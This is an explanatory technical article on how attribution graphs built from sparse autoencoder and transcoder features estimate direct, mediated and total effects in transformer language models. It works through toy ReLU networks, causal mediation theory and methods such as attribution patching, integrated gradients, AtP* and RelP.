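# How attribution graphs over sparse features represent nonlinear and mediated effects

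## Sparse features and the ways to measure influence between them

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a neural network produced a particular output. Its nodes are pieces of the network's internal state, most of them "features" that people can often name. Each edge has a number that estimates how strongly one node raised or lowered another's value. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute. Researchers apply it mostly to large language models, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every possible next token a score, called a logit. These scores determine each token's probability.

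Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, drew such a graph for a model that had completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". In each path, features active on the word contribute to features that promote its first letter in the right position. These contribute to a feature that promotes "DAG" as a whole, which raises the "DAG" logit. The word features also have direct edges to the logit. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, an effect the graph's edges leave out.

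Such omissions matter a great deal. One feature can affect another directly or through a chain of other features, and at most steps the response is not proportional to the change that causes it. Anyone who assigns a single number to an edge has to decide which part of this influence the number measures.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and updates it layer by layer. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on the fact that this vector is a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding (a fixed vector for that token), and every layer adds its output.

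A layer gets its input by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, and whatever it adds to the stream stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Two layers can therefore interact even when many other layers separate them. The product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight, gives the strength of the connection between them.

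Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, each of which computes an attention pattern. For every position, the pattern contains a set of weights, summing to one, over that position and the ones before it. The head linearly projects the stream at each of those positions, takes the weighted average of the projections, and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that different weight matrices determine where a head moves information from and what information it moves.

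An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a fixed nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome back. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block of a transformer as two additions:

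x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs),  x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here x is the stream before the block and x″ the stream after it.

### Features, errors and graphs

Neurons look like the natural nodes for a graph, but a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, offers other units. It is a small network that rewrites a vector x from inside the model as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. In the form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give, with E and D for the encoder and decoder matrices and b and c for constant vectors (biases), the steps are:

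p = Ex + b,  f = σ(p),  x̂ = Df + c

The vector p contains one pre-activation per feature. The activation function σ sets most of these to zero, and its output f contains the activations. Each column of D is one feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping the number of active features small.

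Three activation functions are common. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. JumpReLU has a threshold θ for each feature. It returns the input if it exceeds θ and zero otherwise, so a feature's activation jumps from zero to θ as its pre-activation crosses the threshold. TopK keeps the k largest positive pre-activations at a position and discards the rest. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) uses public TopK SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M that keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position.

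Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why a threshold is useful. When a feature is absent from the input, its pre-activation is low but not always negative, and ReLU lets the small positive values through. Lowering the bias removes them but also shrinks the activation when the feature is present. A threshold removes these false positives without changing the activations of features that are present.

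No SAE reconstructs its vector perfectly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with 64 times as many features as the vector has entries, and the reconstructions still missed between 1 and 15 percent of the variance. The paper accounts for the missing part, ε, by writing x = x̂ + ε and giving ε its own node. These error nodes influence later nodes but have no interpretation. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, they also have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

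A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to approximate an MLP layer's output from the vector that enters the layer. An SAE describes what is in the stream at one place, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation, using sparse features in place of neurons. People seem to find the two kinds of feature about equally easy to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which kind each was, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

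With features in hand, a researcher can build the graph. Ameisen and colleagues use four kinds of node: active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, errors, and output logits. An edge from source s to target t has the weight

activation of s × (derivative of t's pre-activation with respect to the activation of s)

where the derivative counts only connections that pass through no other node. Even with roughly a hundred active features per token, the edges of a short prompt can run into the millions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by a fifth.

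An SAE by itself shows only which features activate on which inputs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) therefore classes it as a correlational tool. Testing whether a feature causes anything requires intervening on it, and the result depends on how the change propagates through the model.

### Where the response stops being proportional

If every step between two features were linear, doubling the source would double its contribution, and one number could describe their relation for every input. Four parts of a transformer with sparse features make some of these steps nonlinear.

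A single SAE feature is typically a dense combination of MLP neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that tracing how an early SAE feature affects a later one through an MLP layer may mean following an infeasible number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The derivative across the layer changes with the input, so its value on one prompt is not a reliable guide to its value on another.

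Attention patterns are another source of nonlinearity. Each pattern comes from a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the scores are products of quantities computed from two positions. A head is linear when its pattern is fixed, but changing a feature may alter the pattern, and the head then brings in information from other positions.

A transformer normalizes the residual stream before each layer's input and again before the logits, dividing it by a measure of its overall size. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) writes the logits as the sum of all layer outputs times a fixed matrix, divided by a scale σ (not the activation function above) that depends on that same sum. The logits are therefore linear in the layer outputs only while σ is fixed, and enlarging one feature enough slightly shrinks every other contribution.

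The last nonlinearity is the feature's own activation function. A ReLU feature stays at zero while its pre-activation is negative. A TopK feature can become inactive even when its own pre-activation hasn't changed, because other features' pre-activations have risen enough to push it out of the top k.

Methods for drawing attribution graphs handle the model's nonlinearities differently. Marks and colleagues take derivatives through the model's original layers. Dunefsky and colleagues replace the MLP with a transcoder, so no neurons lie between one feature and the next. Ameisen and colleagues do the same and also freeze attention patterns and normalization at their values on the original prompt, which leaves the features' activation functions as the only nonlinearity.

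### Direct, mediated and total effects

Epidemiologists studied the difference between direct and mediated effects long before attribution graphs existed. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined these effects for both linear and nonlinear systems. One of Pearl's examples, taken from earlier work in the philosophy of causation, is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also makes thrombosis more likely, so the pill may raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy. Its net effect in a group of women is therefore a poor guide to what the drug does in the body.

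The definitions rest on an operator written do(X = x). It means that an experimenter sets X to the value x, whatever would normally have determined X, and lets everything downstream respond. Take a source s with original value s₀ and new value s₁, and a target t. Write M for all the variables in between, M₀ for their original values, and M₁ for the values they take once s has become s₁. Then:

- total effect = t(do(s = s₁)) − t(do(s = s₀))
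- direct effect = t(do(s = s₁, M = M₀)) − t(do(s = s₀))
- mediated effect = t(do(s = s₀, M = M₁)) − t(do(s = s₀))

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the source and holds the intermediate variables M at their original values, M₀. To measure the mediated effect, the experimenter leaves the source unchanged and sets M to M₁, the values it would have taken if the source had changed. Pearl calls these effects "natural" because the system itself produces M₀ and M₁. Holding M at a chosen level instead gives a "controlled" direct effect, which in a nonlinear system may depend on the level. Pearl also defines an effect for any selection of paths, in which the change passes along the chosen links and every other link receives its original value.

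Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this scheme to language models. In one example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, about 92.6. To measure the part of the effect that passes through a particular neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man". To measure the part that bypasses the neuron, they change "nurse" to "man" and hold the neuron at the value it had with "nurse".

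Marks and colleagues score each feature by its "indirect effect" on the output, a term that can mislead. They run the model on one prompt, set the feature to the value it has on another, and record the change in the output. This measures an indirect effect of changing the prompt, with the feature as the mediator, but it is the total effect of changing the feature itself, because the model recomputes everything after the feature.

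Epidemiologists cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug, and Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial of the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Network researchers can run a language model on the same prompt any number of times under any intervention, as Vig and colleagues note, so their remaining difficulty is arithmetic.

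In a linear system, the direct and mediated effects add up to the total effect. Suppose t = αs + βm and m = γs, and s changes by Δ. The direct effect on t is αΔ, the effect mediated by m is βγΔ, and the total effect is (α + βγ)Δ. The direct effect is the same whatever value m is held at, because βm then only adds a constant to t.

The direct effect of s on t and the effect mediated by m add up to the total effect whenever t is a function of s plus a function of m, even if both functions are nonlinear. They don't add up to the total when s and m interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose t = s × m, and s changes from s₀ by Δs while m changes from m₀ by Δm. The direct effect is m₀Δs, the mediated effect is s₀Δm, and the total also includes Δs × Δm, which belongs to neither. Transformers contain many such products. For example, an attention head multiplies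 an attention pattern by the content it moves, and both may depend on the same earlier feature.

The extra piece is a product of two changes, so it becomes negligible when both are small. A first-order estimate, which is the derivative at the original input times the size of the change, ignores it. By the chain rule, the first-order estimates along all the paths always sum to the first-order total, so finding that they do in a graph built from derivatives is no evidence that the real effects sum to the real total.

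In *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004) examined the simplest case, where an exposure, an intermediate and an outcome are each either present or absent and no effect changes direction between individuals. An individual can then respond in 18 ways, six of which involve interaction between exposure and intermediate. The decomposition is reliable only if nobody in the population responds in any of those six ways, and Kaufman and colleagues concluded that epidemiologists could almost never justify that assumption. This count of logical possibilities doesn't show how common interaction is inside a language model, but a model whose features detect combinations of other features must have some.

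### A network small enough to work by hand

Let a source feature have the activation a = 2. It acts on two intermediate features, m and n, and the pre-activation t of a target depends on all three:

m = ReLU(a − 1) = 1,  n = ReLU(1 − a) = 0,  t = 0.5a + 2m − 3n = 3

The direct edge from a to the target has weight 2 × 0.5 = 1. The edge from m has weight 1 × 2 = 2, and n contributes nothing because it is inactive. The weights sum to 3, which is exactly t, so the edges fully account for the target's value.

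The total influence of a on t includes its direct effect and its effects through other features. At a = 2, m changes one for one with a, while n does not respond. A small change in a therefore changes t at a rate of 0.5 directly and 1 × 2 = 2 through m. Multiplying the combined rate of 2.5 by the activation of 2 gives a first-order total of 5, of which 1 is direct and 4 passes through m.

Setting a to zero drops the feature m to 0 and raises n to ReLU(1) = 1. The target t becomes 0 + 0 − 3 = −3, a fall of 6. If n had been held at zero, t would have fallen by only 3, to 0.

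| Route from a to t | First-order estimate of the fall | Actual fall when a goes to zero |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 1 | 1 |
| through m | 4 | 2 |
| through n | 0 | 3 |
| all routes | 5 | 6 |

The actual falls add up to the actual total, even though the network is nonlinear, because t is a weighted sum of a, m and n with no interaction among them. The errors are all in the estimates for single routes, and each error has its own cause.

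The estimate for the path through m is too high by 2. The derivative extrapolates m linearly from 1 to −1, but the ReLU stops m at zero. m therefore falls by 1 instead of 2, and the weight of 2 doubles this error. The error can be detected without removing anything, because m contributes only 2 to the target, so removing the input to m cannot lower the target by 4.

The estimate misses the whole effect of a through n because, at a = 2, the ReLU of n is on its flat part, where the derivative is zero. Its output rises above zero only when a falls below 1. A graph that displays only active features has no node for n, although half of a's effect on the target comes from keeping n inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found a real case of this kind, in which features for well-known people or things suppress features that promote declining to answer. Explaining why a model did answer requires the suppressed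 features, which the graph does not show by default.

The overall estimate of 5 is close to the true 6 only by luck, because one error of +2 and another of −3 mostly cancel. An experimenter who checked only the total might trust the estimates for the individual routes too much. This evidence seems to support the advice in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatise on the theory of deep learning, to treat large attribution scores as a shortlist of candidate edges and then test those edges by intervention. The treatise's reason is that attention patterns, nonlinear gates and normalization may all change when someone intervenes.

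The accuracy of the first-order estimate also depends on the size of the intervention. As long as a stays above 1, the target falls by 2.5 for each unit taken from a, and the estimate is exact. Below 1, m is inactive and n is active, and the slope becomes 3.5. The average slope from 2 to 0 is 3, and 3 × 2 gives the correct drop of 6. Some methods therefore average derivatives over many intermediate strengths. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does this when it traces how a concept vector injected into a model affects whether the model detects it, because the ReLUs of the SAEs and the softmax of attention change the derivatives as the injection gets stronger.

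Software for computing derivatives ordinarily returns 2.5 for the response of t to a, which combines all the routes from a to t. To get 0.5, the effect of the direct route alone, the programmer uses a stop-gradient, which tells the software to treat m and n as constants. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses stop-gradients for a different kind of node, pieces of the model's weight matrices. It stops the derivative at every piece other than the source, and it notes that a direct effect found this way may still skip many layers, since the residual stream connects them all.

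### Causes that need each other

In the small network, t was a pre-activation. Suppose instead that the target is a feature that applies a ReLU to t. Setting a to zero then lowers the feature's activation from 3 to 0, and the ReLU removes the part of t's fall below zero. The direct effect alone would lower the activation by 1, and the mediated effect alone would lower it by 3, since it takes t to −2. Together they also lower it by 3, so adding the ReLU is enough to stop the two effects from summing to the total effect.

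The cleanest case is a conjunction. Let two features have the activations a = b = 1 and let the target be

t = ReLU(a + b − 1) = 1

The target is active only if both inputs, a and b, are active. Removing a, b, or both lowers its activation from 1 to 0. The two individual effects therefore sum to 2, twice the joint effect.

The edges here are correct. Each has weight 1, and with the bias of −1 they sum to the correct pre-activation. They also correctly predict a pre-activation of −1 after both removals, but the target's ReLU sets negative values to zero. No other weights would match the experiments, because a's number and b's number would each have to be 1, and so would their sum. Assigning 1/2 to each input gives the correct sum, but then neither number matches the effect of removing that input.

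The discrepancy reverses when both inputs are off at the start. Switching on a or b alone has no effect, so the separate effects sum to zero, but switching on both produces 1. Whether separate effects overstate or understate the joint effect therefore depends on the starting point, which for an attribution graph is always the original prompt.

If b depends on a, the conjunction becomes a problem of mediation. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and whom the treatment helps only in the presence of aspirin. Without aspirin, the treated patient does not recover, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing, the mediated effect is zero too. But the patient recovers with both, so the total effect is 1, which is not the sum of the direct and mediated effects. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change always equals its mediated effect minus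 the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change removes the treatment but leaves the aspirin. The patient then no longer recovers, so the direct effect of the reverse change is −1 and the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear system, the reverse change has the same direct effect with the opposite sign, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and mediated effects.

Conjunctions also help explain why features form chains. A single feature that applies ReLU to a sum can test whether two inputs occur together, but it cannot test for every condition. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that should be active exactly when two digits add up to 5. If its inputs are features for the individual digits, its pre-activations on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So if it is active on both correct pairs, it must also be active on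 at least one wrong pair. The model therefore needs an intermediate layer of features that respond to particular combinations of digits, and these features must mediate part of each digit's influence on the answer. Features of this kind appear in the addition graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

Redundancy is the reverse of conjunction, in that either input is enough to activate the target. An example is t = a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1), which equals 1 when a = b = 1. Removing one input leaves t unchanged, and removing both lowers it to 0. The derivatives at the original point are also zero, so a first-order graph gives neither input any weight. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists this among the known problems of circuit discovery, because methods that disturb one component at a time fail to find components that back each other up.

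McGrath and colleagues measured something similar in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how the direct contributions of all later layers to the top-scoring token changed. In several cases, a later attention layer increased its contribution and made up for part of the loss, while later MLP layers that had been counteracting the original signal counteracted it less. The difference between these reactions matters for graphs because a derivative taken on the intact model can't describe a backup that turns on only when the original is missing. A derivative does capture the erasure in McGrath and colleagues' toy version, where the MLP subtracts the signal and so responds linearly. Over 1,209 factual prompts, the compensation was most regular at layer 23, where it accounted for 92 percent of the variance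 in how later layers changed. It was never complete past layer 13, so removing a layer there still had a total effect, though a much smaller one than the direct effect would suggest.

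## Edges found by differentiating through the model's nonlinearities

Marks and colleagues build graphs called sparse feature circuits, taking the nodes from SAEs and the edges from derivatives through the model's original layers. This method doesn't replace any layer with an approximation, but each edge is the derivative of a nonlinear function and describes that function reliably only near the prompt used to compute it.

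### From two prompts to a weighted edge

The method compares two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt). It also requires a metric y, a single number computed from the model's output, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The graph should show how changing the noun from singular to plural affects the model's choice of verb.

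The first step inserts the SAEs into the model's computation. Marks and colleagues trained one SAE for the output of every attention layer, one for the output of every MLP layer, and one for the residual stream at every layer. Wherever the model computes one of these vectors x, the program substitutes x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the SAE's sum of features and ε is its error. This equals x exactly, so the model's output stays the same. The feature activations and the error are now separate variables, and one backward pass (which computes derivatives from the output back towards the input) gives the derivative of y with respect to each of them.

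The program computes the error as ε = x − x̂. If it also differentiated this step, raising a feature's activation would raise x̂ and lower ε by the same amount, so every feature would get a derivative of zero. A stop-gradient on ε prevents this, but derivatives can then reach earlier layers only through the SAE's encoder, so they lose whatever the error carries. Marks and colleagues therefore add a pass-through gradient, which overwrites the derivative at the vector before the SAE with the derivative at the vector after it during the backward pass. Earlier layers then receive the same derivatives as in the unmodified model.

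The second step estimates how much each node matters. The program runs both prompts, records every node's value on each, and computes

effect of node s ≈ (∂y/∂s) × (s_patch − s_clean)

where ∂y/∂s is the derivative of y with respect to s at the clean prompt. Neel Nanda introduced this estimate in 2022 under the name attribution patching. It is a cheap substitute for activation patching, which sets the node to its patch value and runs the model again. Activation patching needs a separate run for every node, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching covers all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. Marks and colleagues keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. If there is only one prompt, they use zero as the patch value,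 so the estimate describes an ablation.

The third step gives weights to the edges. For a source s and a target t with no other node between them, the weight is

(∂y/∂t) × (∂t/∂s) × (s_patch − s_clean)

The last two factors estimate how much the target t changes when the source s takes its patch value, and the first factor converts that into a change in the metric. The corresponding experiment would set t to the value it would have if s had changed, while every other node that s feeds directly still receives the original value of s.

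These weights are in units of the output, whereas the edges of Ameisen and colleagues are in units of the target's pre-activation. A source that strongly drives a target can therefore have an edge near zero if the target has little net effect on y. The factor ∂y/∂t includes every path from the target to y, so only the source-to-target part of the edge is a direct effect.

When the target is an error node, t is a vector, and a naive program would need one backward pass for each of its entries. Marks and colleagues need only two passes in total, because they treat ∂y/∂t as a constant, take its dot product with t to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to the source.

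### Subtracting what other edges already count

A feature in the residual stream before a layer can reach a feature in the stream after it in two ways. The stream carries it along unchanged, and the layer's attention and MLP respond to it and add their responses to the stream. The derivative ∂t/∂s combines both. But the graph already has edges into and out of the attention and MLP features, so using the full derivative for the edge from stream to stream would count their part twice. Marks and colleagues subtract it:

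direct derivative = ∂t/∂s − Σ (∂t/∂i) × (∂i/∂s)

where the sum runs over the intermediate nodes i. Some nodes are vectors, so the derivatives are in general Jacobians, tables that list the derivative of each entry of one vector with respect to each entry of another.

The small network from the previous section shows what goes wrong without the subtraction. Suppose t is the metric and a falls from 2 to 0. The full derivative of t with respect to a is 2.5, so the edge from a to t would have a weight of −5. The edges from a to m and n have weights of −4 and 0, so the edges leaving a would sum to −9, although the first-order total is −5. Subtracting the product through m, 2 × 1, leaves a direct derivative of 0.5 and a weight of −1, which brings the sum of the edges to −5.

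In Pythia, the output of each attention or MLP layer equals the sum of its features, constant and error, so subtracting the products through all of them removes the layer's entire effect. The remainder is the target encoder's direct response to the source's direction in the residual stream. For an active ReLU feature, this is a fixed dot product of two vectors, much like the virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues. The subtraction has to include the errors and the weak features. If a program omits an intermediate node to save time, the effect that passes through it stays in the supposedly direct edge.

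Pythia computes a layer's attention and MLP in parallel from the same input, so each indirect path through the layer passes through only one of them. GPT-2 computes attention first and feeds its output to the MLP. David Udell, who rebuilt the algorithm for GPT-2 small and described the results on the forum LessWrong, lists the corrections this requires. Let A be the residual stream before a layer, B the attention output, C the MLP output and D the residual stream after the layer. The edge from A to D needs corrections for three indirect paths: A→B→D, A→C→D and A→B→C→D. The edges from A to C and from B to D need one correction each.

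Subtracting the products of full derivatives through B and through C removes too much, because it removes the route A→B→C→D twice. Suppose that every link has a strength of 1. The full derivative of D with respect to A is then 4, one for each route, and the full derivatives from B to D and from A to C are both 2. Subtracting the products through B (1 × 2) and through C (2 × 1) leaves 0, although the direct link from A to D has a strength of 1. One factor in each product has to be a direct derivative. With the direct derivatives from A to B and from A to C, the products are 1 × 2 and 1 × 1, and the remainder is 1.

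Udell's graphs were disappointing even with the corrections. For each of five prompts, Udell took the feature with the largest estimated effect at the last token and looked at which tokens it promoted. These matched the model's top prediction for only two prompts, where the model predicted the closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". The strongest edges into those two features came from features whose meaning was unclear or which promoted casual exclamations. Udell concludes that SAE features fitted separately at each place in the model cannot form full explanations, and that features spanning several layers probably can. Five prompts on one small model are fair evidence that the graphs failed as explanations, but weaker evidence that fitting the features separately was the cause. The edges may also be numerically correct even when nobody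 can interpret the features they connect.

### What the Pythia-70M circuits recovered

Marks and colleagues had more success with a narrower task, in which a model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (y with the circuit − y with nothing) / (y with the full model − y with nothing)

They ran the model "with the circuit" by replacing every node outside it with its average value, and "with nothing" by replacing all nodes this way. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model. On average across four sentence structures, fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour. With neurons as nodes, explaining half took about 1,500.

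That work, in 2024, used a model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues' 2025 version added Gemma 2 2B, which is about thirty times larger. The comparison with neurons also somewhat favors the features, because a single error node stands for a whole vector. When the researchers removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance collapsed; removing those of the attention and MLP layers did less damage. They also counted only nodes from layer 2 onwards, since earlier ones tend to respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences.

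The researchers labelled a whole circuit by hand for one sentence structure, with prompts like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete" rather than "managers". Some features detect the number of the subject and directly promote matching verb forms. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help to move the number information to its end, where the model predicts the verb. To keep the labelling manageable, the researchers set a high threshold, and the resulting 86 nodes have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so a circuit can make sense even when it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

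Faithfulness measures whether the graph contains the right nodes. During the test, the model computes all the connections among those nodes as usual, so every edge weight in the graph could be wrong without lowering the score. Marks and colleagues checked the estimates for nodes more directly by comparing them with the results of activation patching on 30 prompts. The first-order estimates were mostly good, but too small for the MLP in layer 0 and the residual stream in the early layers.

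### Averaging the derivative along a path

The remedy that Marks and colleagues chose for their nodes is integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to explain predictions in terms of inputs. It averages the derivative over N points on the way from one value of the node to the other:

effect of s ≈ (s_patch − s_clean) × (1/N) Σ ∂y/∂s, with each derivative taken at s = α s_clean + (1 − α) s_patch

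Marks and colleagues use N = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9. If only one node's value changes and the model recomputes everything after it, the estimate approaches the true total effect as N grows, because integrating a function's slope along a path gives its change.

In the small network, this average is 3, the slope that gave the true fall of 6. Two samples, at a = 1.5 and a = 0.5, are enough to find it.

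This takes extra computation. A node's derivative has to come from a run in which that node has an intermediate value, and nodes in different layers can't share such a run without disturbing each other, so the computation grows with both N and the depth of the model. Nodes that do not depend on each other, such as the features of one SAE, can share a run, but then they all move together, so each node's estimate is its share of their joint effect rather than the effect of removing it alone. For example, if a and b both fall from 1 to 0 in the conjunction ReLU(a + b − 1), the slope for each input is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each gets an effect of −1/2. The two add up to the joint effect of −1, although removing either input alone would also have lowered the output by 1. For the redundant pair, where the one-point estimate was zero for both inputs, the same procedure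 also gives each of them −1/2, so it does find components that back each other up.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) scores edges with less computation than sparse feature circuits require. It studies edges between whole attention heads and MLPs; GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges. The input to each component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones. The standard first-order score for an edge, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in the source's output by the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's input. Only addition lies between that output and that input, so the score measures a direct link and needs no subtraction. Sparse feature circuits need subtraction because they place extra nodes on the residual stream itself.

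Their variant, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the derivatives. The same runs work for every layer, and five blends are enough in practice. Hanna and colleagues report that moving each node separately, as in sparse feature circuits, is slower and performs about equally well. In EAP-IG, the embeddings move in a straight line between the two prompts, but the values inside the model may not. Because the formula still multiplies the average derivative by the net change, the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the real change in the output.

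EAP-IG also works with metrics that EAP cannot use, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the output probabilities before and after an intervention, a natural measure of damage. At the clean prompt this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its derivative is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this because it also takes derivatives on blended prompts, where they are not zero. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. Circuits from actual activation patching were sometimes better than both, so some approximation error remained. Researchers still use both formulas, for example in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that both require a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one, which is easy to write for verb agreement and much harder for open-ended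 text.

A path need not connect two prompts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* follows the strength r of a concept vector that the researchers inject into Gemma3-27B before asking whether it notices anything unusual. The derivative of a feature with respect to r shows how strongly the feature responds to the injection, and the derivative of the output y with respect to the feature shows how much it matters for the answer. Ranking features by one of these or by the other gives lists that overlap only in part, so the method, steering attribution, multiplies them. It then integrates over the strength:

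importance of feature s = (1/Δy) ∫ (∂y/∂s) × (∂s/∂r) dr

weight of the edge from s to t = (1/Δy) ∫ (∂y/∂t) × (∂t/∂s) × (∂s/∂r) dr

Here Δy is the total change in y as the injection goes from zero to full strength. The edge formula has the same three factors as in sparse feature circuits, but the change in the source is now taken at each step inside the integral. Unlike in EAP-IG, the parts add up to the total, with the importances summing to 1 over any "complete cut". A complete cut is a set of nodes that intercepts all influence from the injection to the output, with no node downstream of another. All the residual stream features and errors at one layer form such a cut.

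When a falls from 2 to 0 in the small network, this kind of integral gives 1 for the direct route, 2 for the route through m and 3 for the route through n. These values exactly match the actual falls in the previous section's table.

The most important feature in the experiment promotes the answer "No". It is most active without any injection and weakens as the injection strength grows in either direction, so its response forms an inverted V. The slope at or near the peak is a poor guide to how far the activation will fall. This feature is a prominent node in the integrated graph for the concept "bread". That agrees with the interventions, in which ablating the 200 strongest features of its kind lowered the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Removing all the earlier features that seemed to suppress it roughly doubled its activation. This supports the sign of many edges taken together,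 though not the weight of any single one.

Computing the node scores for K strengths takes about as much compute as 4K forward passes, however many features there are. Computing edges takes another pass for each source or target, so the researchers do this only for high-importance features.

### Repairs that keep a single backward pass

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which attribution patching overlooks an important node. Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each.

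The first situation is a saturated attention pattern. If a head places nearly all its weight on one position, a small change in its scores has almost no effect, so the derivative is close to zero. Patching in values from another prompt may change the scores enough to move the weight elsewhere. AtP\* therefore computes the new attention weights exactly and uses derivatives only for what follows. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The same idea works for ReLUs. In the small network, computing the new values of m and n exactly (0 and 1) and multiplying the changes by their weights gives the correct effects of 2 and 3. This works because t is linear in m and n, whereas the later layers of a language model are not linear in their inputs.

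The second situation is cancellation. Suppose a node has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so the total is 1. If curvature causes a 10 percent error in the indirect part, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the node drops far down the ranking. AtP\* goes through the layers one at a time, sets the derivative through that layer's output to zero, and recomputes all the estimates. It then averages the absolute values of each node's estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 10, which raises the node's average. This takes one additional backward pass per layer.

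On Pythia-12B, both repairs reduced the number of overlooked attention nodes, and most of the gain came from computing the attention weights exactly. The second repair recovered the three most severely underestimated neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, consistent with the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so different effects must have cancelled. Averaging over many prompt pairs made the second repair less useful, because the cancellations depend on the prompt.

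Kramár and colleagues judged the estimates by how early the most important nodes appeared in the ranking, which they intended as a first filter before activation patching. They did not test whether the sizes of the estimates were accurate, so their evaluation does not support relying on the size of an edge weight.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the derivative itself. Their coefficients come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of rules for passing a prediction back through a network so that the total is preserved from layer to layer. In practice, most of the rules treat part of a nonlinear operation as a constant:

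- For normalization, the rule holds the divisor constant.
- GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. The rule holds Φ(x) constant.
- Where a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, the rule halves the result, since the derivative would count the product once for each factor.

There is also a rule that freezes attention patterns, but the experiments did without it.

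The rule for GELU replaces the derivative with Φ(x), the slope of a straight line from the origin to the point on the curve at x. This slope suits removals better than increases. At x = 1, the output and Φ(1) are both 0.84, while the derivative is 1.08. Reducing the input to zero lowers the output by 0.84, as the rule predicts and the derivative does not. Raising the input to 2 adds 1.11, which is closer to the derivative's prediction. For a ReLU, the rule's slope equals the derivative, so the rule would fix none of the errors in the small network.

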